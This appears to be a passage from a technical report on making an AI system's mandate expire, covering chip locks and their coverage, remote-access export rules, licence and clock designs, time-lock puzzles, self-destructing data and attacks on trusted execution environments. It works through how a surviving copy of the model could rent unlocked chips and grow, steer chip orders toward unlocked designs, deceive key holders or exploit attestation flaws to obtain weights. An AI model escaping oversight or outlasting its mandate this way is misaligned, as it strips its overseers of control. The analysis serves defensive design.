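The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Two ordinary servers, with eight accelerators each, have 1,280 GB in total, which leaves 280 GB after the weights are loaded, so 16 accelerators is a reasonable estimate for one working copy. If the copy could run at the seven-fold compression that Brown and colleagues' results suggest, its weights would fit on two accelerators. One copy can also handle several tasks at once using the same loaded weights.

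### How many chips exist, and how many have a lock

Most public figures for the number of AI chips come from Epoch AI, which counts them in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that would perform as many 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which roughly 12 to 16 million were operating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million. Differences of this size are unsurprising, because the upper bound of most intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the lower bound. Sixteen chips are roughly a millionth of any of these totals.

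Epoch AI found in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of 20 million at the end of 2025 would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) still put the total at 20 million in August 2026 and reported a projection of 200 million by the end of 2028. The calculations below use 20 million, which is probably too low by now.

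H100-equivalents also understate how much hardware could run a copy, because they measure arithmetic power, while a copy needs memory and fast access to it. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has only about 15% of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But it describes the H20 as arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model.

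Nobody seems to have published a count of chips without a lock, but their share must be close to 100%. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, and says its chips have no kill switches. A lock on Nvidia's products alone would not cover Google's TPUs, among others. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one supplier's TPU shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

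Tracking covers little more of the stock. CBS News reported that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 processors. Even if all of them were B200s, which Epoch rates at about 2.5 H100s each, they would make up just over 1% of the stock. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that operators could decline to install the tool. Nvidia has since required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use it if they want official partner status, but does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

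The table shows how many copies could run on the remaining unlocked chips if locks covered most of the stock. It treats each H100-equivalent as one 80 GB chip.

| Share of the stock with locks | Unlocked H100-equivalents | Room for copies of 16 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 million | 250,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 12,500 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 1,250 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 125 |

US companies control about 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to Satariano and colleagues, so the first row shows roughly the effect of locking all of those companies' chips. Locks would have to cover more than 99.9999% of the stock to leave too little unlocked hardware for even one copy.

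Locking chips already sold would require a retrofit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could probably design and test one form of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. But someone would first have to find the chips, and their owners would have to cooperate.

### What smuggling and remote access show

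ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 17,500 to 780,000. Even 17,500 chips would be enough for over 1,000 copies. ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 has a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. These figures show that large numbers of advanced chips can go missing from official view, but not that an AI could obtain them, since the smugglers were people with money, companies and contacts.

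A copy would only need access to chips, which it could get by renting them, and outsiders know even less about who rents chips. ChinaTalk names remote access and smuggling as the two main reasons nobody can estimate China's computing power precisely. Even for a company as prominent as Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) gives only a wide range for its use at the end of 2025, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google presumably knows the true figure, but an outside body checking how many chips a lock covers would not.

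Counting chips isn't enough, because even a complete count of the chips in a building doesn't show whose programs they are running. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is an example. The US Commerce Department began examining it in 2024 over possible export violations, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of Nvidia's processors there.

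Until recently, US export authorities did not treat this as their concern. They had advised that the service of providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued a rule that takes the opposite position. Anyone exporting advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China and certain other countries. (This is a government permit, not the signed message that unlocks a chip.)

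The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s. Data centres that share workloads count together. The rule does not cover customers with no link to the listed countries, or chips in US data centres, although the United States has more than 70% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch estimates in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

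These limits make sense for a rule about foreign companies, but they leave unexamined most of the hardware that a copy might use. The threshold alone would leave room for 47 copies running on 16 chips each. To support an expiry mechanism, a customer check would have to cover every customer in every country and apply to anyone using more than a few servers.

Designers could count every chip with an unidentified user as unlocked hardware, which would copy the way the rule treats missing information. Under the rule, a seller must be able to show what checks the data centre made on its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the authorities presume that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), foreign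 data centres that were already providing the restricted access have 90 days to obtain a licence. Their applications could give officials better data on how much computing power they had been renting out unnoticed.

### Usable hardware becomes more common

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability falls during a model's mandate, even though the model's weights stay the same size. Compression improves, software becomes more efficient, new chips do more, and developers learn to get the same skills from smaller models. How fast this happens depends on what one measures.

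Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. At those rates, the cost would fall by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.2 during a six-week mandate, but after a year an individual could afford to run a copy that previously only a company could. The fall in cost is partly due to cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it overstates the fall in the number of chips needed.

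Model size gives more direct evidence. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, its 32 billion parameters would fit on one 80 GB accelerator. But several benchmarks are a narrow sample, and a small model that matches a large one on them may still be much worse at running a long, complicated operation.

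Chips themselves improve more slowly. Epoch's index of "agentic inference" estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model is working through a long task. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1). A GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, according to ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But a test with a real model reached only about half the GB300's calculated capacity, and Epoch expects a smaller improvement of about 2.2-fold from the next generation.

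These estimates are too far apart to say how many chips a copy will need in five years, but they imply that any rule defining a "capable" chip by a fixed level of performance will cover a shrinking share of the usable hardware. The definition can stay as it is for a six-week mandate, but somebody would have to keep lowering the threshold for a mandate of a year or more. If enough ability eventually fits on consumer computers, locks on data-centre chips won't prevent a copy from running on those computers.

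### Chips made during the mandate

If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold during a one-year mandate will provide about 62% of total capacity by the time it ends. For a five-year mandate, the share would be 99%. Growth may well slow before then, since Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Fast growth in the stock of chips helps designers, because a requirement to lock all new chips would soon cover most of the stock. But the chips people already own would stay unlocked until they wore out. If the stock grew a hundredfold and every new chip had a lock, 99% of the stock would be locked, but 20 million H100-equivalents would still be unlocked.

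It also gives the AI a chance to influence its future hardware. A system that directs industrial production or advises a government could recommend a chip without a lock because it is cheaper or quicker to make, order more machines than the emergency needs, or help design a chip whose lock has a flaw. Each decision might look reasonable to the people who approved it. Makers can reduce this risk by keeping chip design, orders for accelerators and the rules about locks outside the mandate. People who do not depend on the AI would also need to compare finished chips with the approved design and count what leaves the factory. Scher and Thiergart think the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and they favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres.

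### A surviving copy may have little power

Sixteen chips would be enough to run a copy of the system. But if the original had used 16,000, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, the copy would have only a thousandth of its computing power. It would also have lost its credentials, its laboratories and its right to give orders.

The copy would need money and electricity to regain that scale. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the midpoint of that range, it paid about $15,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of more than 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 GW, or about 0.67 kW each. A data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips.

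| H100-equivalents | Rent per year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (one copy) | $240,000 | 21 kW |
| 758 (just above the export threshold) | $12 million | 1 MW |
| 16,000 (a large mandate) | $240 million | 21 MW |

A project on the scale of the last row would be hard to hide. Its owners would need a large contract or their own building, and the US already advised exporters in 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 MW. But a copy on the scale of the first row would look like an ordinary small customer. It would cost about $28 an hour to run, close to what one skilled worker earns, and could do several jobs at once. If it could find paying work and someone to hold the money, it might cover its costs and then expand. Doubling its hardware ten times would take it from 16 chips to more than 16,000.

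So the size of a surviving copy on the day of the lapse matters less than whether anyone can stop it from growing. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to limit growth, which is to build chips into groups of, say, 128 with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run a model to answer questions but could not usefully join others to train a new one. It could still hold eight copies of the trillion-parameter model, so the limit constrains what a surviving copy can become without preventing it from running.

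### How much coverage is enough

Each of the three views implies a coverage figure, though none has been published. People who expect a smarter system to find a way around the expiry date would count even one copy that can wait and grow as a failure, so fewer than 16 suitable chips can remain within its reach. Omohundro's long-term design, in which all AI runs on proven infrastructure, implies the same standard. No existing or proposed measure comes close to meeting that standard, so on either view a deadline set in the next few years has to rely on the weights never getting out.

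Petrie's goal for the embedded off-switch is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That is 0.05% of the stock, so locking 99.95% of chips would achieve the goal even if someone gathered every unlocked chip in one place. Locking far fewer could be enough if the unlocked chips belonged to many owners who all checked their customers, because the copy would then have to deceive many of them at once. Customer checks could therefore make up for much of what locks cannot yet do.

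The share of chips with locks is therefore a poor measure by itself. Designers should also know how much memory the unlocked chips hold, how many of those chips have an identified user, and how much capacity a customer can rent before anyone verifies their identity. Inspectors could establish some of this by visiting data centres and counting chips, which Scher and Thiergart say could start immediately if governments allowed access. Auditors could test the identity checks by posing as new customers and recording how many chips they obtained before anyone asked for identification.

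## Can a clock or a cipher make a model expire?

A lock on a chip ends a mandate on time only if there is a reliable way to establish that the deadline has passed. Designers can solve most of this problem by moving the clock off the chip. Some researchers have tried to replace the lock by building the expiry into the data, so that an encrypted file becomes unreadable on a set date. But no cipher yet makes a model expire while it is in use on ordinary chips.

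### Four ways to tell that the deadline has come

| How the device judges the deadline | What the makers have to trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internal clock | Its power supply and its first setting | A loss of power stops or resets it |
| Network or satellite time | Whoever controls the signal's route to the device | A false or late signal makes the date look earlier than it is |
| Count of operations | Memory that nobody can wind back | Someone restores an old count, or uses the allowance slowly |
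| Fresh licences tied to nonces | The authoriser's own calendar and signing key | The authoriser signs after the deadline, or a nonce repeats |

The mortal AI that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would rely on an internal clock. A quartz clock would be accurate enough, since one that drifts by 20 parts per million is wrong by less than an hour after five years. But the clock needs power continuously until the deadline, even while the chip is being shipped or repaired. If its battery fails, it may stop or go back to a default date, and either would postpone the deadline. Designers can make the device treat any interruption to the clock as an expiry and refuse to run until the authoriser resets it, though a flat battery would then shut the system down.

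A device that gets the time from a network or satellites depends on whoever controls its network cable or the area around its antenna. During a mandate, that may be the AI or people who follow its instructions. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that a single sensor might be hacked and suggest checking several against one another. Several satellite services received through one antenna would still amount to a single sensor.

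A digital signature stops anyone from forging a time message, but a genuine message can still be delivered late. A signed message dated 1 March proves only that the date is 1 March or later, and enforcing a deadline also requires a limit on how much later it could be. The device could get that limit by sending out a nonce and stopping unless a signed answer came back promptly. The time service would then act as an authoriser, because the device could not run without its answers.

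### An allowance measures work rather than time

A chip can count operations without any outside signal. If it can perform at most *r* operations a second, an allowance of *N* operations lasts at least *N*/*r* seconds, with no upper limit. Counting clock cycles instead helps only partly, because the chip can run at a lower clock speed. The licence in Petrie's firmware proposal, meant to last about a week, would last 77 days if the chip ran at a tenth of the assumed speed.

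The effect is larger across a whole site. Suppose 16,000 locked chips each have one day's allowance left, counted in operations, when the authoriser stops issuing licences. If all the chips work at once, they stop within a day. But if a copy of the model needs only 16 chips, and groups of 16 work in turn, the allowances last 1,000 days.

Running the system slowly does not increase the total amount of computing it can do, so a count may be enough if the makers mainly fear what the system could calculate. A count is a poor limit on authority, because a system needs very little computing to send an order. The fix is a counter that runs whenever the chip has power, at a speed that software cannot change.

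The security blocks in Petrie's embedded off-switch lose their allowance whenever the power goes off, so nobody can restore an old count to them. A design that keeps its count through a power cut needs memory that changes in only one direction. For blocks that number their licences instead of using random nonces, Petrie suggests antifuses, which are tiny components that a high voltage alters permanently. Such a block writes one antifuse per licence, so about 2,000 are enough for five years of daily licences. The high voltage comes from outside the block and could fail, so the block should refuse any licence it cannot record.

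Designers could use the same memory to limit the number of renewals, although Petrie does not propose this. A block with only 42 antifuses could never accept a 43rd daily licence, so a six-week mandate would hold even if the system deceived the key holders into signing another. However, nobody could extend the mandate on those chips even for a good reason, and the makers would need to include a few spare antifuses for restarts.

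### Leaving the date to the authoriser

The main version of the embedded off-switch contains no clock. A valid answer to a fresh nonce proves that the authoriser signed the answer after the chip generated the nonce, so the chip never has to establish the date. The authoriser checks the date and decides whether to sign.

This replaces thousands of clocks within the system's reach with a few that the makers can keep outside it. Key holders in different cities can check the date without relying on the same network. Under a threshold scheme, at least *k* of them would have to believe a false date for it to work. The computers they sign on should not get the date from any network that the mandate covers, and should show the period a licence covers before anyone approves it. The deadline then depends on whether these people can refuse to sign.

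A nonce does not limit how late someone can use a licence. If a valid answer arrives a month late, a chip still waiting for it will accept it and run for one more licence period. The chip can prevent this by discarding any nonce not answered within a set number of cycles.

That limit must allow for ordinary network failures. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to send nonces and licences by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. The makers could plan this route in advance and keep it outside the system's authority.

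### A puzzle that takes a set time to solve

Cryptographers have been trying since the 1990s to tie a secret to a date without a clock. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a set time had passed. They needed a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A key short enough to guess in that time would not work, because a thousand computers could search for it a thousand times as fast.

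They chose repeated squaring:

1. The sender picks two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product, *n*, along with a starting number, *a*.
2. The sender estimates how many squarings a second, *S*, the solver's computer can perform. For a delay of *T* seconds, the puzzle needs *t* = *T* × *S* squarings.
3. The sender encrypts the message with an ordinary key, *K*, and publishes *K* + *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*. ("Mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*.)
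4. The solver squares *a* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder each time, and subtracts the result to recover *K*.

The sender can skip the squarings by using the secret primes. The sender calculates φ = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), reduces the exponent to *e* = 2^*t* mod φ, and gets the same answer from *a*^*e* mod *n*.

For example, let *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, so that *n* = 253 and φ = 220. Let *a* = 2, *t* = 8 and *K* = 100. The solver's eight squarings give

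4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31.

The sender instead calculates 2^8 = 256 and divides by 220, which leaves a remainder of 36. The sender then calculates 2^36 mod 253 = 31. The published number is therefore 100 + 31 = 131, and the solver recovers *K* as 131 − 31 = 100.

The shortcut saves little with numbers this small. But if *n* has 2,048 bits, the sender needs only a few thousand multiplications however large *t* is, while the solver may need trillions. Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to divide the squarings among many computers. Factoring *n* would let the solver use the shortcut, but if the primes are large enough, factoring would take far longer than doing the squarings.

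A puzzle like this is an unreliable timer. MIT published one in 1999 that required about 80 trillion squarings. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in 2019, 15 years earlier than MIT had expected, after running an ordinary desktop processor for three and a half years. A second team, with specialised hardware and a new squaring method, expected to need only two months, about 21 times as fast. Nobody had found a way to avoid the squarings, but Rivest said that the computing resources needed for each one had fallen by much more than he predicted.

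A puzzle can also open too late, because the delay begins only when a computer starts work on it. A ten-year puzzle that someone begins five years late opens after 15 years. Rivest and colleagues thought the method might suit delays of less than a month and preferred trusted agents where the timing had to be precise.

### Timed release opens a secret and expiry has to close one

In their alternative to puzzles, several independent agents each publish a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. The sender splits the key *K* into shares and has each agent encrypt one share with the secret it will publish at the chosen time. Once a threshold number of agents have published, anyone can recover *K* and read the message. The scheme still works if some agents disappear, and the message stays hidden if fewer than the threshold leak their secrets early. These agents could be the same institutions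 that hold the keys for a mandate.

Puzzles and agents both keep a secret unreadable until a chosen date and readable from then on. Rivest and colleagues write that agents allow the message to be rebuilt at the chosen time "and at any later time". An expiring model needs the reverse, with weights that are readable throughout its mandate and unreadable to everyone afterwards. Everyone who has had the key must therefore lose it, while timed release only has to keep people from learning the key too early.

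Publishing a shutdown code on the expiry date would not solve this, because the code would be a stop signal and the system could block it. The agents could support an expiry if they stopped publishing secrets on that date and the chips could not run without the newest one. But the published secrets would then be licences, and the locks in the chips would end the mandate.

### Why copied data does not vanish

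A computer can copy ordinary data perfectly, so deleting the original or letting its key expire has no effect on a copy that someone has already decrypted. An expiry date inside the file works only if the program that opens the file checks it, and someone with a copy can use a program that doesn't. A model is especially exposed because chips need its weights in usable form for as long as it runs.

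*Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known system for self-destructing data. It encrypted a message with a random key, split the key into shares, and scattered them across Vuze, a public file-sharing network of more than a million computers. Vuze discarded stored entries after about eight hours. Once too few shares remained to rebuild the key, every copy of the encrypted message should have become unreadable, without anyone deleting anything.

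The timing worked well in tests on the real network. About 1% of keys stored in one piece disappeared too soon, and about 5% survived long after eight hours. Splitting each key into 50 shares, with 45 needed to rebuild it, reduced both failure rates to less than one in 1,000. A stricter threshold of 99 shares out of 100 made messages unreadable after only four hours, because losing two shares destroyed a key.

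In 2010, Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* that they could recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages after their supposed expiry. Vanish had relied on the false assumption that no attacker could read more than a small fraction of the network's stored data before it expired.

Vanish's designers had considered this threat and estimated that an attack would cost about $860,000 a year. The real cost was about $5,900. They had extrapolated from a private network of 8,000 nodes and assumed that attackers would use inefficient software. They also estimated only what it would take to recover a quarter of the messages. Under the 45-of-50 rule, an attacker who sees 86% of the shares can read a quarter of the messages, but one who sees 93% can read nine-tenths.

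Wolchok and colleagues conclude that a system that relies on limiting how much an attacker can retrieve may fail completely if the estimate of that amount is wrong by a factor of ten. Ordinary encryption leaves a far wider margin. An egress cap is a limit of this kind, so the makers should set it well below the level their calculations allow. They should also avoid borrowing a system built for another purpose. Vanish needed data to disappear, but it relied on Vuze, which kept about 20 copies of every entry because its users wanted data to survive.

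Even if Vanish had worked flawlessly, it would not have held an AI to the expiry date of its mandate. Its designers assumed that attackers would not know which messages they wanted until after those had expired, as when a divorce lawyer demands old emails. For an AI trying to outlast its mandate, the target is clear from the first day, because it needs the model's weights. The designers also state that Vanish cannot protect against a legitimate reader who keeps the decrypted text. The machines that run the model are in the same position as that reader, since they hold the decrypted weights.

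### Destroying the key

Vanish used a public network so that users would not have to trust a central service. Wolchok and colleagues note that simpler methods exist where a trusted third party is acceptable, and a mandate that relies on an authoriser already has one. The makers can therefore encrypt the weights and give the key to a few holders, who destroy it on the expiry date.

Destroying the key disables even forgotten encrypted backups, but it fails if somebody copied the key earlier. The key's holders cannot prove that no such copy exists, because a computer can report that it has deleted a file while keeping another copy. With a threshold scheme, not every holder has to be honest, because the key is lost once too few shares remain to rebuild it, provided nobody rebuilt it earlier.

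The key could arrive with each licence. A locked chip would keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power, and would decrypt the weights only inside its protected boundary. When the licence lapsed, the chip would stop and the site would have only encrypted files. This works as long as nobody has read the key or the weights out of a working chip, so it depends on the hardware as much as the lock does.

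Destroying the authoriser's signing key would make the lapse permanent. Petrie lists the deletion of signing keys as a threat, because it would disable the chips for good, and recommends backups in several places. For a mandate with a fixed end, the makers may want the chips disabled for good. They would need to keep few backups, account for all of them, and use a signing key that works only on the mandate's own chips. Petrie suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from theft.

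### Programs that run only once

If the weights never existed in readable form outside a sealed program, there would be nothing to copy, and the program could limit its own use. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *One-Time Programs*, showed how to convert any program into one that runs on a single input of the user's choice and then "self destructs". The user learns the result and nothing else about the program. They extended the method to programs that run *k* times.

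Software alone cannot limit a program to one run, because a user could copy the program before running it and run the copy on another input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume a simple device, a one-time memory, which stores two secret keys. The user enters a 0 or a 1, receives the corresponding key, and can never obtain the other. The rest of the program is scrambled and works only with the keys the user has received. In the basic construction, every bit of the input needs its own device.

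A prompt of 1,000 tokens, at four bytes each, has 32,000 bits, so one answer would use up at least 32,000 one-time memories. An agent that made a million such calls would need at least 32 billion. The makers would also have to prepare a fresh scrambled copy of the model for every call. Because *k* is a number of uses rather than a date, a system could save its uses for later, just as it could save an allowance of operations.

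The hardware that one-time programs need "does not actually exist", according to a 2022 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, also titled *One-Time Programs*. The post describes an attempt to use the secure hardware in phones and cloud services instead. The review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) also says it is unclear how anyone could build a secure one-time memory by classical means.

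Storing a program in a quantum state is not enough to make it expire if its output is fully determined by its input, even though nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC₀ Adversaries* (2025) explains that a user with good enough quantum equipment could read the output, reverse the computation to recover the original state, and run the program again.

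A language model that picks its words at random can give different outputs for the same input, so that argument does not immediately rule out turning it into a one-time program. However, *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) reports that the strongest definition of a one-time program cannot be achieved for random outputs either, and studies weaker definitions. The reversal also works when the output is nearly certain, as a model's next word often is. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (2026) finds that earlier researchers built strong one-time programs only by assuming special hardware or limits on how long a user can preserve quantum states.

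Work continues on less general versions. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) builds one-time programs from signature tokens, quantum states that each allow their holder to sign one message. If such tokens became practical, they might be more useful for limiting the authoriser than for limiting the model. An authoriser with 42 tokens and no signing key could not sign a 43rd daily licence.

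### Proof that someone has deleted a file

Quantum states, unlike ordinary data, can also provide evidence that a person who held an encrypted file no longer has it. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare this to returning a locked safe. If the person returns the safe before getting the key, the key does not help them later.

Their scheme encodes random bits in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, each in one of two ways that the sender keeps secret. Reading a qubit in the wrong way gives a random result and erases what it held. The bits encoded in the first way hide the message, and those encoded in the second way serve as check bits. To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit in the second way, which recovers the check bits and erases the rest, and then reports the results. A recipient who instead read the qubits in the first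 way to keep the message would have to guess the check bits. With 100 check bits and perfect equipment, the chance of guessing them all is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30.

*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes later schemes with a stronger guarantee, in which the message stays hidden after deletion even from an adversary with unlimited computing power. At least after the deletion, these schemes would not rely on the unproved assumption that ciphers are hard to break.

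But the guarantee covers only someone who has not decrypted the file. A site that runs the model has had both the encrypted file and the key, and its chips hold the decrypted weights as ordinary bits, which anyone with access can copy before returning the qubits. In principle, a computer could run the model without decrypting the weights, and researchers have proposed combining certified deletion with encryption that allows this. The combination would still need hardware that can store and process quantum states, which ordinary AI chips cannot do.

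Certified deletion is therefore better suited to a backup that an outside company stores without the key. Broadbent and Islam's scheme requires only equipment that prepares and measures single qubits, but the company would have to keep those qubits undisturbed until the mandate ended. The scheme also doesn't force the company to delete the backup by the deadline. If no valid certificate arrives, the makers learn only that the company may still have the backup, and they would have to keep the key secret or destroy it.

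## Does the hardware keep its guarantees under attack?

Encryption cannot make weights expire while a chip is using them, so an expiry mechanism must rely on hardware to keep the weights and keys secret. Many servers already contain a trusted execution environment (TEE) for this purpose. Since 2025, researchers have broken the main commercial TEEs, in some cases with physical access to the machine and in others with software alone.

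### What a trusted execution environment offers a deadline

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the TEE in AMD's server processors. It protects a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer and shares a server with others. The program that manages a server's virtual machines, the hypervisor, normally has complete access to them. AMD's design treats the hypervisor as hostile and offers three guarantees:

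- Confidentiality: the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
- Integrity: the hardware detects any attempt by the hypervisor to alter, swap or replay that memory.
- Attestation: someone elsewhere can check which software the chip loaded.

Makers of an emergency system could use a TEE in three ways. They could send the key to the weights only to machines that pass attestation, and those machines would decrypt the weights only in protected memory. The authoriser could refuse licences to machines that fail attestation. The program that counts down a licence could run in a TEE, where an AI that administers the rest of the server couldn't alter it.

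A TEE does not guarantee that the program inside it will keep running. Whoever controls the hypervisor can pause a protected virtual machine at any time, which would keep a countdown inside it from reaching zero. The chip should therefore stop whenever it stops receiving signals from the countdown.

The guarantees also depend on trusting other parties. Asad and colleagues list the company that physically hosts the machine and the chip maker, which must have left no backdoors in the design and no exploitable flaws in the firmware. Attestation identifies the program the chip loaded but doesn't show whether that program has flaws.

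### Physical attacks for less than $1,000

Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a physical attack on TEEs to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026). Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a remote verifier would have trusted them fully.

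The researchers used a stolen key to sign false attestations for programs that had no TEE protection. They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends TEE protection to AI chips, while running work outside any TEE. Nvidia's scheme relies on the TEE in the server's main processor, according to SecurityWeek, so it fails when that TEE does. The researchers did not have to break into the Nvidia chip.

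Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had exposed similar weaknesses in servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5.

All three attacks violate the assumption, which the chip makers state openly, that nobody with physical access will tamper with a running server. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it plans no fix for the same reason. Encrypted memory protects against someone who reads the memory chips offline, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), but not against someone who attaches equipment to a running machine.

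A patch can't restore trust in these processors because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory. These circuits use a weaker method than earlier TEEs so that they can protect 1 TB instead of 512 MB. Intel has indicated that they can't be changed by updating the microcode, the processor's built-in low-level instructions. Programmers can add protection in software, but The Hacker News (2025) reported that this is likely to be expensive. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

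The effect on a deadline depends on what the makers use the TEE for. A stolen attestation key would not unlock Petrie's embedded off-switch, which checks licences with a public key. The greater danger is to the weights. If the makers send the decryption key to any machine that passes attestation, one compromised server could obtain it with a false attestation. Redundancy across thousands of security blocks doesn't prevent this, because the key only has to leak once.

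The authoriser's signing key could be at risk too. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a program's signing keys from a TEE on a recent AMD processor. Holders of the authoriser's key should therefore keep their shares of it in dedicated security modules, not in a TEE on an ordinary server.

An AI that cannot act physically would need a person to install the equipment. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, according to a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). An AI authorised to run a data centre might have that control, so its makers should ensure that nobody who takes instructions from it can open the servers.

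### An attack that needs only software

A result from May 2026 matters more for an AI that can't physically handle the hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation with AMD's current type of TEE. The attacker in their threat model controls all the ordinary software on the server and can replace its firmware, but doesn't need physical access to the machine.

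AMD had designed these keys to expose chips that run outdated firmware. Each firmware version has its own key, which the chip derives from a root secret by repeated hashing. A hash is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. If *s*ᵥ is the secret value for version *v*, then

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = hash(*s*ᵥ).

Someone who breaks into an old firmware version can calculate the values for older versions but not for newer ones, so they can't pretend to have installed a later update. The scheme fails if anyone obtains the root secret, because every other value can be calculated from it. With that secret, Shen and Qin could produce valid attestations for any firmware version.

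The assumption that no software could get at the root secret failed. AMD and the researchers disagree on whether this needs a new fix. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin about the first stage of the attack, describes that stage as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. The bulletin doesn't cover how the secret is extracted. In April 2026 AMD told the researchers that one of its experts saw no need for action on the second stage, because it depends on the first.

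AMD's reply doesn't solve the authoriser's problem, because an update helps only if the authoriser can confirm that a chip has installed it, and a forged attestation can name the newest version. Part of Milan's boot code is permanent. Most of the repairs that Shen and Qin propose involve that code or the circuits around the secret, so they would protect only new chips. Designers should treat attestations from Milan processors as unreliable, whatever version they report.

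Other flaws that software can exploit have been fixed more effectively. When researchers found a weakness in how AMD processors check microcode, AMD issued an update and let protected virtual machines confirm through attestation that the fix was active. This confirmation is useful as long as the secret behind the attestation is safe.

Physical attacks are also harder to hide. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a blockchain company that uses TEEs, calls them "loud" because several people have to obtain the equipment, get past the guards and install it. The essay puts software attacks that a single insider with privileged access could carry out at the quiet end of its scale. An AI that administers servers is in much the same position as that insider.

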